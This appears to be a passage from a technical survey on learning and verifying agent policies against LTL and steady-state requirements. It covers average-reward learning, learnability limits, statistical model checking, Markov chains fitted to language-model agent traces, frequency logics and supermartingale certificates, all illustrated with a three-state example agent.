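$$V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{0.5}{1-0.4\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{careful}} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.8\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Always direct | Always careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, training favours the policy "always direct", which satisfies the formula with probability 5/6, over "always careful", which satisfies it with probability 1. Adding a reward of 1 for every later step in "succeeded" does not change this ranking, because it multiplies both policies' values by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

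The ranking flips at $\gamma = 0.9375$, but this threshold depends on probabilities that the user does not know. If the careful route found the tool on 2% of attempts instead of 20%, the threshold would be 0.996. Alur and colleagues prove that even for plain reachability, no fixed choice of rewards and discount factor gives the right policy for all transition probabilities, including when the reward can depend on the whole history. Several published methods are correct once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and in practice users pick a high default and hope that it is high enough. A very high discount factor also slows learning and can make it unstable.

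### Average reward instead of discounting

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) maximise the long-run average reward instead, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. Their agent learns in a single unbroken run, whereas earlier methods regularly reset the environment to its initial state. Resetting is easy in a game but often impossible in an industrial process.

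The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the relative value of each action and an estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it computes the error

$$\delta = r - \bar r + \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and adds $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are small positive numbers. The estimate $\bar r$ converges to the best average under several conditions. The agent has to keep trying every action, the step size $\alpha$ has to shrink at a suitable rate, and the MDP has to be communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state.

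The method covers only absolute liveness formulas. A formula is in this class if some run satisfies it and adding any finite sequence of labels to the start of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. In LTL, these are the satisfiable formulas $\varphi$ that are equivalent to $F\varphi$. Examples are F tool, G F tool and F G home.

The formula ¬danger U tool falls outside the class, because a run that begins home, tool satisfies it, but the same run with danger added at the front violates it. Kazemi and colleagues point out that weakening any satisfiable formula $\varphi$ to $F\varphi$ brings it into the class. Here the weakening drops the requirement to avoid danger until the agent reaches the tool. F (¬danger U tool) means the same as F tool, because the until formula holds automatically at the moment the agent reaches the tool.

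### Resetting the automaton

The three-state environment is communicating, but its product with an automaton may not be. For example, F G ¬danger ∧ G F tool requires that danger eventually stops for good and that the agent visits the tool infinitely often. In the product, the agent guesses when danger has stopped for good, and the automaton then accepts at every visit to the tool. If danger returns after the guess, the automaton enters a trap. An agent that guesses too early in its only training run would stay in the trap and earn no further reward.

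Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state while the environment stays where it is. This makes the product communicating, because from any pair of environment and automaton states the agent can travel to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton, and then reach any pair it could have reached at the start.

The agent receives a penalty $c$ for each reset, so that it does not reset forever. A policy that never resets has an average reward of at least 0. A policy that resets on a fraction $p$ of its steps has an average reward of at most $(1-p) - p|c|$, which is negative if $|c| > 1/p$. The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a large enough penalty makes every one that keeps resetting worse than a policy that never resets. The best policy then resets only finitely often, and the finite history before the last reset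 cannot cause a violation of a formula in this class.

The same action would be unsuitable for ¬danger U tool, because an agent that met danger first could reset the automaton from "failed" to "waiting", find the tool, and earn the same long-run average as an agent that never met danger.

How large the penalty must be again depends on the unknown probabilities. Suppose the three-state agent, trained on F G ¬danger ∧ G F tool, always goes direct and resets after every danger. For each step from home, it spends on average 0.5 steps at the tool, 0.1 in danger and 0.1 on resets, so its average reward is

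$$\frac{0.5 - 0.1\,|c|}{1.7}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the default in the paper's experiments, this is 0.24. The "always careful" policy earns only 1/6, so training favours the direct policy, which violates the formula with probability 1. The penalty has to exceed about 2.2 to reverse the ranking. If the direct route led to danger with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, and still to the tool with probability 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed about 250. Using average reward removes the discount factor, but the penalty has the same weakness.

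### Experiments with average reward

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two methods based on discounting, one by Hahn and colleagues (2019) and one by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020). In the first experiment, no method could return the environment to its initial state. For each method and test problem, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each.

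On many problems, the older methods learned only policies that satisfied the formula with probability 0, whichever of the 200 combinations of settings was used. On every problem, at least some of the new method's combinations reached probability 1. Many others failed, so a user still has to find good settings. A model checker could identify the successful combinations because the test environments were known.

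In the second experiment, the older methods could restart the environment, but the new method still could not. The researchers tuned all settings by hand until each method learned an optimal policy. The table gives training times in seconds for five of the ten problems.

| Problem | Product states | Average reward | Hahn | Bozkurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
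| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was fastest on three of the ten problems and tied for fastest on another. It was slower than both older methods on the two largest products. Its advantage is that it works without restarts, but it is not generally faster where restarts are possible.

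The paper also gives a method for maximising average reward among the policies that satisfy a formula. The agent normally receives the ordinary reward, but at each step it switches with a small probability to a second mode, in which it receives less reward until the automaton accepts. On all seven test problems, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum on six problems and 0.1 below it on the seventh. With a reward of 1 at the tool, this method would maximise the time spent there. It cannot impose separate bounds on several labels, such as at least 25% of the time at the tool and at most 5% in danger.

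### Average rewards for every ω-regular property

When the environment is not communicating, a reward of 1 for each accepting step can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the requirement. Suppose an agent must choose once between two regions. If it chooses the first, it gets there with probability 0.9 and then visits the tool every second step forever, but otherwise it ends up in a dead end. If it chooses the second, it always gets there and visits the tool every tenth step. The second choice satisfies G F tool with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the first. However, the first has an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the second, so training favours the first.

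*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this by giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting part of the product, whether or not the step itself is accepting. The average reward is then the probability of settling in such a part. However, an agent with a "wait" action could collect this reward by waiting at home forever, inside an accepting component but without visiting the tool. The paper therefore selects small accepting components with one permitted action per state and rewards only runs that eventually commit to one of them. Such a run visits every state of its component again and again, so it satisfies the formula.

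This construction works for every ω-regular property, including ¬danger U tool, and for all transition probabilities. It answers a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. They had already shown that for G F tool, no reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment, so the rewards have to depend on the environment's states and actions. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, even in multichain MDPs, by solving a sequence of discounted problems. The algorithm converges only in the limit, and the user cannot tell at any particular step how close the current policy is to the optimum.

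### Why no finite amount of data is enough

Suppose each visit to danger breaks the agent for good with probability $10^{-6}$. The model then has a fourth state, "broken", which leads only to itself. Under "always direct", the agent on average visits danger once every 16 steps and breaks after about 16 million steps. In the long run it spends all its time broken and none at the tool.

A log of a million steps contains about 62,500 visits to danger, and with probability 94% none of them breaks the agent. A log with no break looks exactly like one from the original environment. From it, we would estimate that the agent spends 31% of its time at the tool, when the true long-run frequency is 0. We would also conclude that going direct gives the agent more time at the tool than "always careful", which never enters danger and really does spend a sixth of its time at the tool. A longer log can reveal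 this defect, but a break with probability $10^{-9}$ would still go unobserved.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn this kind of argument into a theorem. They use a standard definition of learnability, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but must not depend on the transition probabilities.

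An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number N such that the first N steps of any run determine whether the formula holds. For example, "reach the tool within five steps" is learnable, but ¬danger U tool, G ¬danger and G F tool are not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In the terms of the example agent, both routes from home usually lead straight back home. One of them leads to the tool with probability $p$ and the other leads to danger with probability $p$, and the agent does not know which is which. The right choice satisfies ¬danger U tool with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0. Until the agent has left home at least once, it can only guess. After $N$ samples it has seen no departure with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two environments. The failure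 probability is therefore at most $\delta$ only if

$$\tfrac12 (1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 samples if $p = 0.001$ and 2.3 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. The number grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

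Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in existing algorithms. They lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to learn a near-optimal policy in 90% of attempts. The number rose steeply. In practice, a user would not know the value of $p$.

Alur and colleagues proved independently that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties such as G ¬danger. They attribute this to a lack of robustness. In their example, lowering two probabilities from 1 to $1-\delta$, for any positive $\delta$, changes the optimal policy to one that succeeds with probability 0 in the original environment. Tiny changes in probabilities can also cause large changes in long-run averages, as the breakable agent shows. Discounted rewards are robust to such changes because events in the distant future contribute little, and PAC algorithms exist for them.

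### Knowledge that restores guarantees

A known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is enough to rule out hidden rare events. If every possible outcome of an action has probability at least 0.01, the chance of never seeing a given outcome in 459 tries is below 1%. With a lower bound of $10^{-6}$, reaching the same confidence takes 4.6 million tries. The bound must come from knowledge of the environment, such as how a machine works, because no data can show that rarer outcomes don't exist.

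Alur and colleagues also discuss guarantees for when the learner knows the transition graph, meaning which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For a fixed policy, the graph determines the recurrent classes, so no data is needed to check whether a formula holds with probability 1. For example, if the graph has an arrow from danger to "broken", then "always direct" ends up broken.

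Computing numerical answers still requires data. As long as the set of possible transitions stays the same, small errors in the probabilities can no longer make the answer jump, but the agent may have to wait a long time for informative events. Suppose both routes from home can lead to the tool and to danger, and each attempt to take either route has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving home. The graph alone does not show which route is better, so the agent has to wait for these rare departures to find out. Some algorithms therefore also require the time the process takes to settle as an input.

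The user can instead accept a weaker result. Adding a deadline to the formula makes it learnable. Yang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that stops after a fixed time and returns a policy with a bound on its error. The bound is valid, but it can be as large as 1, and a bound of 1 gives no information about the policy.

### Checking a fixed policy from data

Checking a finished policy is easier than learning one because only the outcomes of the actions it takes matter. Rare events still limit such checks. Three statistical approaches are available, each with different assumptions.

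**Sampling runs.** Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times and counts the runs that satisfy the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, rounded up. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs, whether the environment has three states or three billion. The environment doesn't even have to be a Markov chain. The method does assume that the runs are independent, that they all start under the same conditions, and that the simulator matches the environment in which the agent will work.

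Each run also has to end, so the method suits properties with a deadline. For ¬danger U tool, a tester can stop every run after a fixed number of steps and count the undecided runs once as failures and once as successes, which gives a lower and an upper bound. Under "always direct", only about one run in 10,000 is still undecided after ten steps. If the agent leaves home once in a million steps, nearly all runs are undecided and the bounds are close to 0 and 1. For G F tool, every finite run is undecided, so the bounds are always 0 and 1.

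If 10,000 test runs contain no failure, the failure probability may still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. Marzari and colleagues therefore hold that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

**Interval models.** If the data give only a range for a transition probability, an interval model gives a range for the answer. Suppose the direct route leads to the tool with probability 0.5 and to danger with a probability $d$ between 0.05 and 0.15, and otherwise back home. Under "always direct",

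$$\Pr(\neg\text{danger}\;U\;\text{tool}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+d},$$

which lies between 0.91 (for $d = 0.05$) and 0.77 (for $d = 0.15$). The required 0.9 falls inside this range, so the check gives no verdict. The long-run frequency of the tool is between 30% and 32%, which meets the 25% requirement for every value of $d$. The frequency of danger is between 3.2% and 9.1%, so the 5% limit is undecided too.

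If 10% of attempts led to danger, about 140 observed attempts would give an interval of this width. With about 180 attempts and the same percentage, the lower end would rise to 0.056, just high enough to show that the policy falls short of 0.9.

The method assumes that the true probabilities lie in their intervals and that the model has the right states. An interval that starts at 0 can leave a long-run frequency very uncertain, even if the interval is narrow. For example, if the probability of breaking in danger may be anything from 0 to $10^{-6}$, the long-run frequency of the tool under "always direct" ranges from 0 to 31%. Narrowing the interval doesn't change this range unless it excludes either 0 or every positive value.

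Heck and colleagues' method can search for one policy that works in several environments, but its guarantee then covers only the models on a finite list, not those in between.

**Learned chains.** If no model exists, one can count the transitions in recorded runs and build the chain from the counts. Statistical confidence bounds turn the counts into probability intervals, which gives an interval model. The overall confidence level must apply to all the intervals holding at once. With 20 uncertain transitions, for example, 99.75% confidence in each interval is enough for at least 95% confidence that all 20 hold.

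Learned chains need the strongest assumptions of the three. The policy and the environment must not have changed while the data accumulated, every transition that matters must appear in the records, and the recorded states must contain everything that influences the next step. Suppose an agent moves carefully until it first finds the tool, and directly after that. If the records distinguish only home, tool and danger, the learned chain has a single row for home, which mixes careful and direct steps and describes neither phase.

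### Markov chains fitted to traces of language-model agents

With a language-model agent, it is not even clear what a state is, because each step can depend on the whole conversation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), published in April, presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from recorded runs of such agents:

1. It describes each step by features, such as the type of tool the agent called, whether the step was a retry, and any error code.
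2. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states. Two further states stand for final success and final failure.
3. It counts the transitions and adds 1 to every count. With $m$ clusters, the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is $(c_{ij}+1)/(c_i+m+2)$, where $c_{ij}$ is the number of such moves and $c_i$ is the number of all moves from $i$.
4. It runs two tests of fit and computes uncertainty intervals.

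An ordinary reachability calculation on the chain then gives the probability of success within any given number of steps. Every run ends in success or failure, so the chain can't be used to calculate how an agent that runs indefinitely divides its time.

Adding 1 to every count keeps unseen transitions possible, which is sensible with little data, but it also fixes the transition graph in advance. Whatever the traces contain, every cluster in the fitted chain can lead directly to every other cluster and to both final outcomes. With five clusters, a state that the agent left 100 times without ever failing directly still gets a probability of 1/107, or 0.9%, of doing so.

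The first test of fit compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well and penalises extra parameters. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of step counts in the successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

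On simulated traces, the tests together accepted all 30 sets from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 sets from a process that depended on the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of those 15 sets, so only the first test detected this dependence.

A pass is still weak evidence that an agent is Markov. With five clusters, the more complicated chain has about 120 extra parameters, and weak dependence on the past does not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for them. Dependence that reaches further back can go completely undetected. For example, an agent could pick its first three actions at random and then always repeat the action from three steps earlier. Its history determines every later action, but across many runs the last two actions do not help predict the next one. If each step also has the same chance of ending the run, the agent should pass both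 tests.

The main validation has a similar limit. For each of seven simulated agent frameworks, the researchers generated 400 traces, fitted a chain to half of them and compared it with the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But the traces came from Markov chains with added noise, so the experiment shows only that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when one exists. The paper states this limit and leaves tests on real traces, such as those from the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to future work.

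The uncertainty intervals are still useful. For the seven frameworks, the typical 95% interval for a transition probability was about 0.11 wide, slightly wider than the range for $d$ that left it undecided whether the three-state agent met its requirement.

The paper also offers a check that needs no fitted chain. If repeated runs of an agent are independent and have the same success probability $R$, then $k$ runs in a row all succeed with probability $R^k$. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 50% of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is 70%, so the formula gives a 17% probability of five successes in a row, but the actual probability on a randomly chosen task is 31%. Such a gap means that the runs share a hidden condition, here the task's difficulty, which a single chain for all tasks would leave out.

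## Choosing between long-run frequencies and other forms of verification

Long-run frequencies are only one of the things a user can check about an agent. Four questions help in choosing a method:

- Does it examine one decision, a fixed number of steps or an unending run?
- Does it concern the order of events or how often they occur?
- Does it need the transition probabilities?
- How large a system can it handle?

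A steady-state constraint concerns how often an infinite run visits states, and checking it requires the transition probabilities. The calculation can handle chains with several million states, such as the one for the die with 32,000 sides.

### Three figures for danger

For the "always direct" agent starting at home, the probability of danger within two steps is 0.14, the probability of danger eventually is 1, and the long-run frequency of danger is 0.0625. Other policies give different combinations:

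| Policy | Danger within two steps | Danger eventually | Long-run frequency of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0.14 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Careful until the tool, then direct | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Direct until the first danger, then careful | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Always careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-step figure is the risk on a very short mission. It is the sum of 0.1, the probability of going straight to danger, and $0.4 \times 0.1$, the probability of staying at home once and then going to danger.

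The figure for "eventually" is the probability that danger ever occurs, however long that takes. Under "always direct", reaching danger takes 15 steps on average, but the probability would still be 1 if the direct route led to danger only once in a million attempts.

The long-run frequency, one step in 16, matters to someone who has to pay for repairs year after year.

### Where long-run frequencies fit

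Steady-state constraints suit systems that run for a long time and can tolerate individual bad events as long as the total stays low. Availability is a typical example, since a 1% limit on downtime allows about three and a half days a year. Steady-state constraints can also limit the use of a shared resource or the duty cycle of a motor or transmitter, which is how much of the time it is switched on. Atia and Beckus mention aircraft maintenance, where the long-run failure rate of components must stay below a small threshold, and communication networks, which should carry as much data as possible within limits on average delay and lost packets.

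Long-run frequencies are also useful for making an agent divide its attention fairly. If a robot patrols four hospital wards, requiring it to spend at least 20% of its time in each prevents it from neglecting any of them and leaves 20% for travel and charging. A single bound on the total time in all wards would allow it to stay in one ward forever.

These frequencies are shares of steps, not of time. If each step in danger lasts ten minutes and all other steps last one minute, the "always direct" agent spends 6.25% of its steps but 40% of its time in danger. Splitting the danger state into ten one-minute states makes the frequencies match the shares of time.

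### What long-run frequencies miss

No finite opening period affects a long-run frequency. An agent that goes direct for 1,000 steps and is careful from then on has a long-run danger frequency of 0, although it meets danger about 62 times in those first 1,000 steps. If its owner retires it after 1,000 steps, it never reaches the careful period that the long-run frequency describes.

Long-run frequencies also ignore the order of events, so they cannot separate "always direct" from "careful until the tool, then direct".

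A single catastrophe can also have a long-run frequency of 0. The agent that becomes careful after its first danger is certain to meet danger once, which is unacceptable if danger means an explosion. Whether the frequencies reflect the explosion depends on what the model does afterward. If the agent stays in the state "exploded" forever, the long-run frequency of that state equals the probability that an explosion ever happens, and a steady-state constraint can limit it. If the model instead replaces the agent and continues, the explosion may not show up in the frequencies.

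The frequency bounds can be combined with an LTL formula, as Velasquez and colleagues and Křetínský do. The formula ¬danger U tool then requires the agent to avoid danger until it has the tool, and G ¬exploded rules out an explosion, each with a required probability. This covers much of what the frequencies miss but still handles time poorly.

Suppose an agent waits at home and goes direct only once in a million steps on average. It eventually meets danger with probability 1, so G ¬danger has probability 0, the same as for "always direct". If the agent runs for only 10,000 steps, however, its risk is about 0.1%. An LTL formula limited to those steps would need an automaton with about 10,000 states.

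The combination also allows long gaps between visits. An agent can spend 25% of its time at the tool and satisfy G F tool while staying away for a year at a time, if it makes up for these absences with equally long periods of frequent visits.

Atia and Beckus partly cover the opening period, which long-run frequencies don't measure, by limiting the expected number of visits to transient states. In the product for ¬danger U tool, the agent visits the pair (home, waiting) 5/3 times on average under "always direct" and 5 times under "always careful". An upper bound of four would therefore exclude "always careful" for taking too long to find the tool. The bound applies to an average, so individual runs may still take much longer.

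### Checks with a deadline

Time-bounded PCTL attaches a number of steps to the until and "eventually" operators. To find the probability of danger within $k$ steps, let $x_0(s)$ be 1 in danger and 0 elsewhere. Each update keeps the value 1 in danger and sets

$$x_{k}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

in every other state. These are the same updates as in value iteration, but stopping after $k$ of them is correct here, because $x_k$ is exactly the probability that the user asked for. Only rounding errors remain. The cost grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of transitions, so a horizon of a million steps can be slow on a large chain.

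The probability of danger depends heavily on the horizon. For "always direct", it is 0.14 within two steps, 0.50 within ten and 0.97 within fifty. The horizon should therefore match how long the agent will work without supervision.

A deadline inside a nested formula can also limit gaps. The requirement

`P>=1 [ G P>=0.9 [ F<=5 "tool" ] ]`

means that at every moment the agent has at least a 90% chance of being at the tool within five steps. "Always direct" satisfies it. Its chance is 94% from home and 90.2% from danger, and at the tool the condition already holds. "Always careful" fails because its chance from home is only 67%.

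*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, which robotics researchers often use for quantities such as speed or distance. The logic's basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time windows, as in "the speed stays below two metres per second for the next ten seconds". A run also gets a score for how clearly it satisfies or violates the formula. Falsification methods search for a run that violates the requirement. They are good at finding bugs, but a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

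### Average reward

A steady-state constraint is a special case of a bound on the long-run average reward, where the reward is 1 in states with the label and 0 elsewhere. Other rewards can measure energy, delay or money, which may depend on the action as well as the state.

A single reward can hide a loss in one place behind a gain in another. Suppose each step at the tool earns a reward of 1 and each step in danger a reward of −2. "Always direct" then averages $5/16 - 2/16 \approx 0.19$, which is higher than the 0.17 for "always careful", even though "always direct" exceeds the 5% limit on danger. Separate bounds prevent this, and the user does not have to decide how many visits to the tool make up for one visit to danger.

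### Logics that combine order and frequency

Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, add an operator $G^p$ to LTL. The formula $G^p\varphi$ holds on a run if $\varphi$ holds from at least a share $p$ of the run's positions in the long run. In their example, a network service has to shut down for maintenance again and again, but must also answer queries:

$$G F\,\text{maintenance} \;\wedge\; G^{0.95}(\text{query} \rightarrow X\,\text{response}).$$

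Ordinary LTL can require the maintenance but cannot limit how many queries it disrupts.

On a Markov chain, the check uses calculations that have already appeared for the three-state agent. Take $G^{0.8}(\neg\text{danger}\;U\;\text{tool})$ under "always direct":

1. Compute the long-run frequencies inside each recurrent class. Here they are 5/8 for home, 5/16 for the tool and 1/16 for danger.
2. Compute the probability that the inner formula holds from each of these states. It is 5/6 from home, 1 from the tool and 0 from danger.
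3. Average these probabilities, weighted by the frequencies. The result is $\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac5{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac1{16}\cdot 0 = \tfrac56$.
4. If the result is at least $p$, give the states of the class a new label. Then replace the $G^p$ formula by "eventually the new label" and check the resulting LTL formula as usual.

Since 5/6 exceeds 0.8, the requirement holds with probability 1. Step 3 is harder to prove than an ordinary law of large numbers, because whether a formula holds at one position can depend on whether it holds at another.

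The operator applies to single runs rather than to an average over runs. For example, one agent tosses a coin once and then goes direct forever with probability 3/4 or careful forever with probability 1/4. It meets the 25% requirement for the tool on average, but $G^{0.25}$ tool holds with probability only 3/4, because a quarter of the agent's runs fall short.

The operator can also distinguish Huang and colleagues' two routes, which have identical state frequencies. The formula "recharge now and gather two steps later" holds at one of every eleven positions on the first route and at two of every eleven on the second.

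For Markov chains, checking this logic has the same complexity as checking LTL. Synthesis is harder, and even simple formulas can require infinite memory. Forejt and Krčál give an algorithm only for formulas in which every $p$ is 1 and negation applies only to labels, so it doesn't cover the 95% requirement in their example.

A frequency requirement can also apply to a finite interval, so it can cover the opening period, which does not affect long-run frequencies. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2011) defines an operator for requirements such as "the property holds at more than 80% of the time points in this interval". For example, "always direct" spends at least half of its first four steps at the tool with probability 0.45.

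Discounted versions of LTL give each run a value between 0 and 1, with later events counting for less. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, recommends them for training because they keep much of LTL's expressiveness and, unlike LTL in general, can be learned from a bounded amount of data. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives such a learning algorithm for unknown transition probabilities. Because events in the distant future barely affect a run's value, a discounted logic is a poor choice for an agent whose performance matters as much in its tenth year as in its first.

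### Requirements on the whole distribution

If 1,000 "always direct" agents all start at home, about 100 are in danger at the first step, 40 at the second and 76 at the third. In the long run, about 62 are in danger at any time. A rescue team that can help 80 agents at once is therefore large enough for the long-run average but too small for the first step.

A time-bounded query can give the probability of danger at any one step, but the fleet needs a bound on that probability that holds at every step. This is a requirement on the sequence of probability distributions over states. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025), in *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, give the first automated method for ω-regular requirements on this sequence. The labels in these requirements are conditions on probabilities, such as "the probability of danger is at most 0.08".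 The logic PCTL*, which contains both PCTL and LTL, cannot express even simple requirements of this kind.

The check is easy for "always direct" because the distance between the probability of danger and its limit of 0.0625 shrinks by 40% at each step, so after the first step the probability never exceeds 0.08 again. In general, however, the problem is at least as hard as the Skolem and positivity problems, two long-standing open questions about sequences of numbers. The method therefore fixes a simple form for the proof and the policy and uses a solver to find the coefficients. It finds a proof of that form if one exists, but a failed search does not show that the requirement is false.

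### Certificates for continuous systems

For continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, one option is to divide the space into cells and analyse a finite MDP. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) does this for a vehicle whose state consists of two coordinates, a direction and a speed. Finite models can handle rich temporal formulas, but their size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, four dimensions give 100 million cells.

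Supermartingale certificates do not require dividing the state space into cells. They bound the probability of ever reaching danger with a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in danger, and does not increase on average at any step outside danger. The probability of reaching danger is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. The test is the same as for the upper-bound certificates on finite chains, except that $V$ is given by a formula instead of a list of values.

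Suppose a robot's steering error either halves or grows by 20% at each step, with equal probability. The error starts at 1 cm, and 10 cm counts as danger. The function $V(x) = x/10$ meets the conditions because the error shrinks by 15% on average, so the robot reaches danger with probability at most 0.1. The function $V(x) = (x/10)^3$ also meets them and lowers the bound to 0.001. A weak bound may therefore result from a poor choice of function rather than a dangerous robot.

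A similar argument bounds long-run frequencies. Let $V$ again be non-negative, and suppose that on average it rises by at most $u$ on each step that starts outside danger and falls by at least $1-u$ on each one that starts in danger. The long-run frequency of danger is then at most $u$, because otherwise the average of $V$ would eventually become negative. For "always direct", setting $V$ to 1/16 at home, 0 at the tool and 1 in danger proves the exact bound $u = 1/16$.

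Researchers have extended supermartingale certificates from reachability to ω-regular requirements, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) provides probability bounds. The difficulty is finding a function that serves as the certificate. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) automates this search when polynomials describe the system, but the user must supply an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. Researchers do not yet know whether the search can be both fast and guaranteed to find every certificate of the required form.

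### Checking one decision at a time

Neural-network verifiers do not need a model of the environment. The user specifies a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$, and the verifier determines whether the network $f$ maps any input in $X$ to an output in $Y$. For the three-state agent, $X$ could contain every sensor reading that may occur at home, and $Y$ could contain the outputs that select the action "direct".

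Some programs search for a violating input, which takes exponential time in the size of the network in the worst case. Others calculate a set that contains all possible outputs. If that set does not overlap with $Y$, the network is safe on $X$. Otherwise, the program splits $X$ into smaller pieces and tries again.

Finding every unsafe input is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

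Checking single decisions cannot produce any of the three figures for danger, but it can strengthen the calculation that produces them. If a verifier proves that, in every reachable state, the policy picks the same action for all sensor readings that can occur in that state, then sensor noise cannot change the Markov chain.

### Comparing the methods

Methods that check a single decision have shared benchmarks and an international competition. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling the environment, its uncertainty and the temporal requirements. Only three methods in their comparison table cover more than one step. Two use certificate functions from control theory and one uses temporal logic, so none checks long-run frequencies.

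The sizes in the last column of the following table are only a rough guide, because there are no common benchmarks and each method's developers chose their own examples.

| Method | Time span | Order or frequency | Transition probabilities | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network verifier | One decision | Neither | Not needed | Depends on the network and its inputs, not the environment |
| Time-bounded PCTL | Fixed number of steps | Order and deadlines | Needed | Millions of states; cost grows with the horizon |
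| LTL | Unending run | Order | Needed, except to check for probability 0 or 1 | Chain multiplied by the automaton |
| Steady-state constraints | Unending run | Frequency | Needed | Millions of states |
| Average reward | Unending run | Weighted frequency | Needed for checking, not for training | As for steady-state constraints |
| Frequency LTL | Unending run | Both | Needed | As for LTL on Markov chains; synthesis only for special cases |
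| Discounted LTL | Unending run, mostly its early part | Order, with earlier events counting more | Not needed for training | Finite MDPs |
| Distributional requirements | Every step of an unending run | Order of distributions | Needed | Can be hard even for small chains |
| Supermartingale certificates | Unending run | Mostly order | Needed | Infinitely many states, if a suitable function exists and the search finds it |
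| Sampling runs | Fixed number of steps | Either | Simulator is enough | Any size, but rare events need many runs |

Most agents need more than one of these checks. A delivery robot, for example, might need a time-bounded limit on collisions per shift, an LTL formula for the order of its tasks and a steady-state constraint on its time at the charger. All three can use the same Markov chain, as long as the exploration covers every reachable state.

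### What to report about a verified agent

"The agent is verified" means little unless readers know what the check covered. A useful report includes:

- The model, with its states, initial state and transition probabilities, and whether these come from measurements, expert judgement or assumption. The report should also give the duration of a step.
- The exact version of the policy, including any memory, randomisation and rule for replacing invalid actions. For a language model, this also means the prompt, the parser and the sampling settings.
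- The definition of each label and the number of reachable states that carry it.
- The formula in the notation of the program that checked it, with any deadline. For a long-run frequency, the report should state whether the bound holds on average or on almost every run.
- The threshold and the computed value. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* points out, the value settles the question for every other threshold too. A reader who sees 0.83 knows that the agent passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.9.
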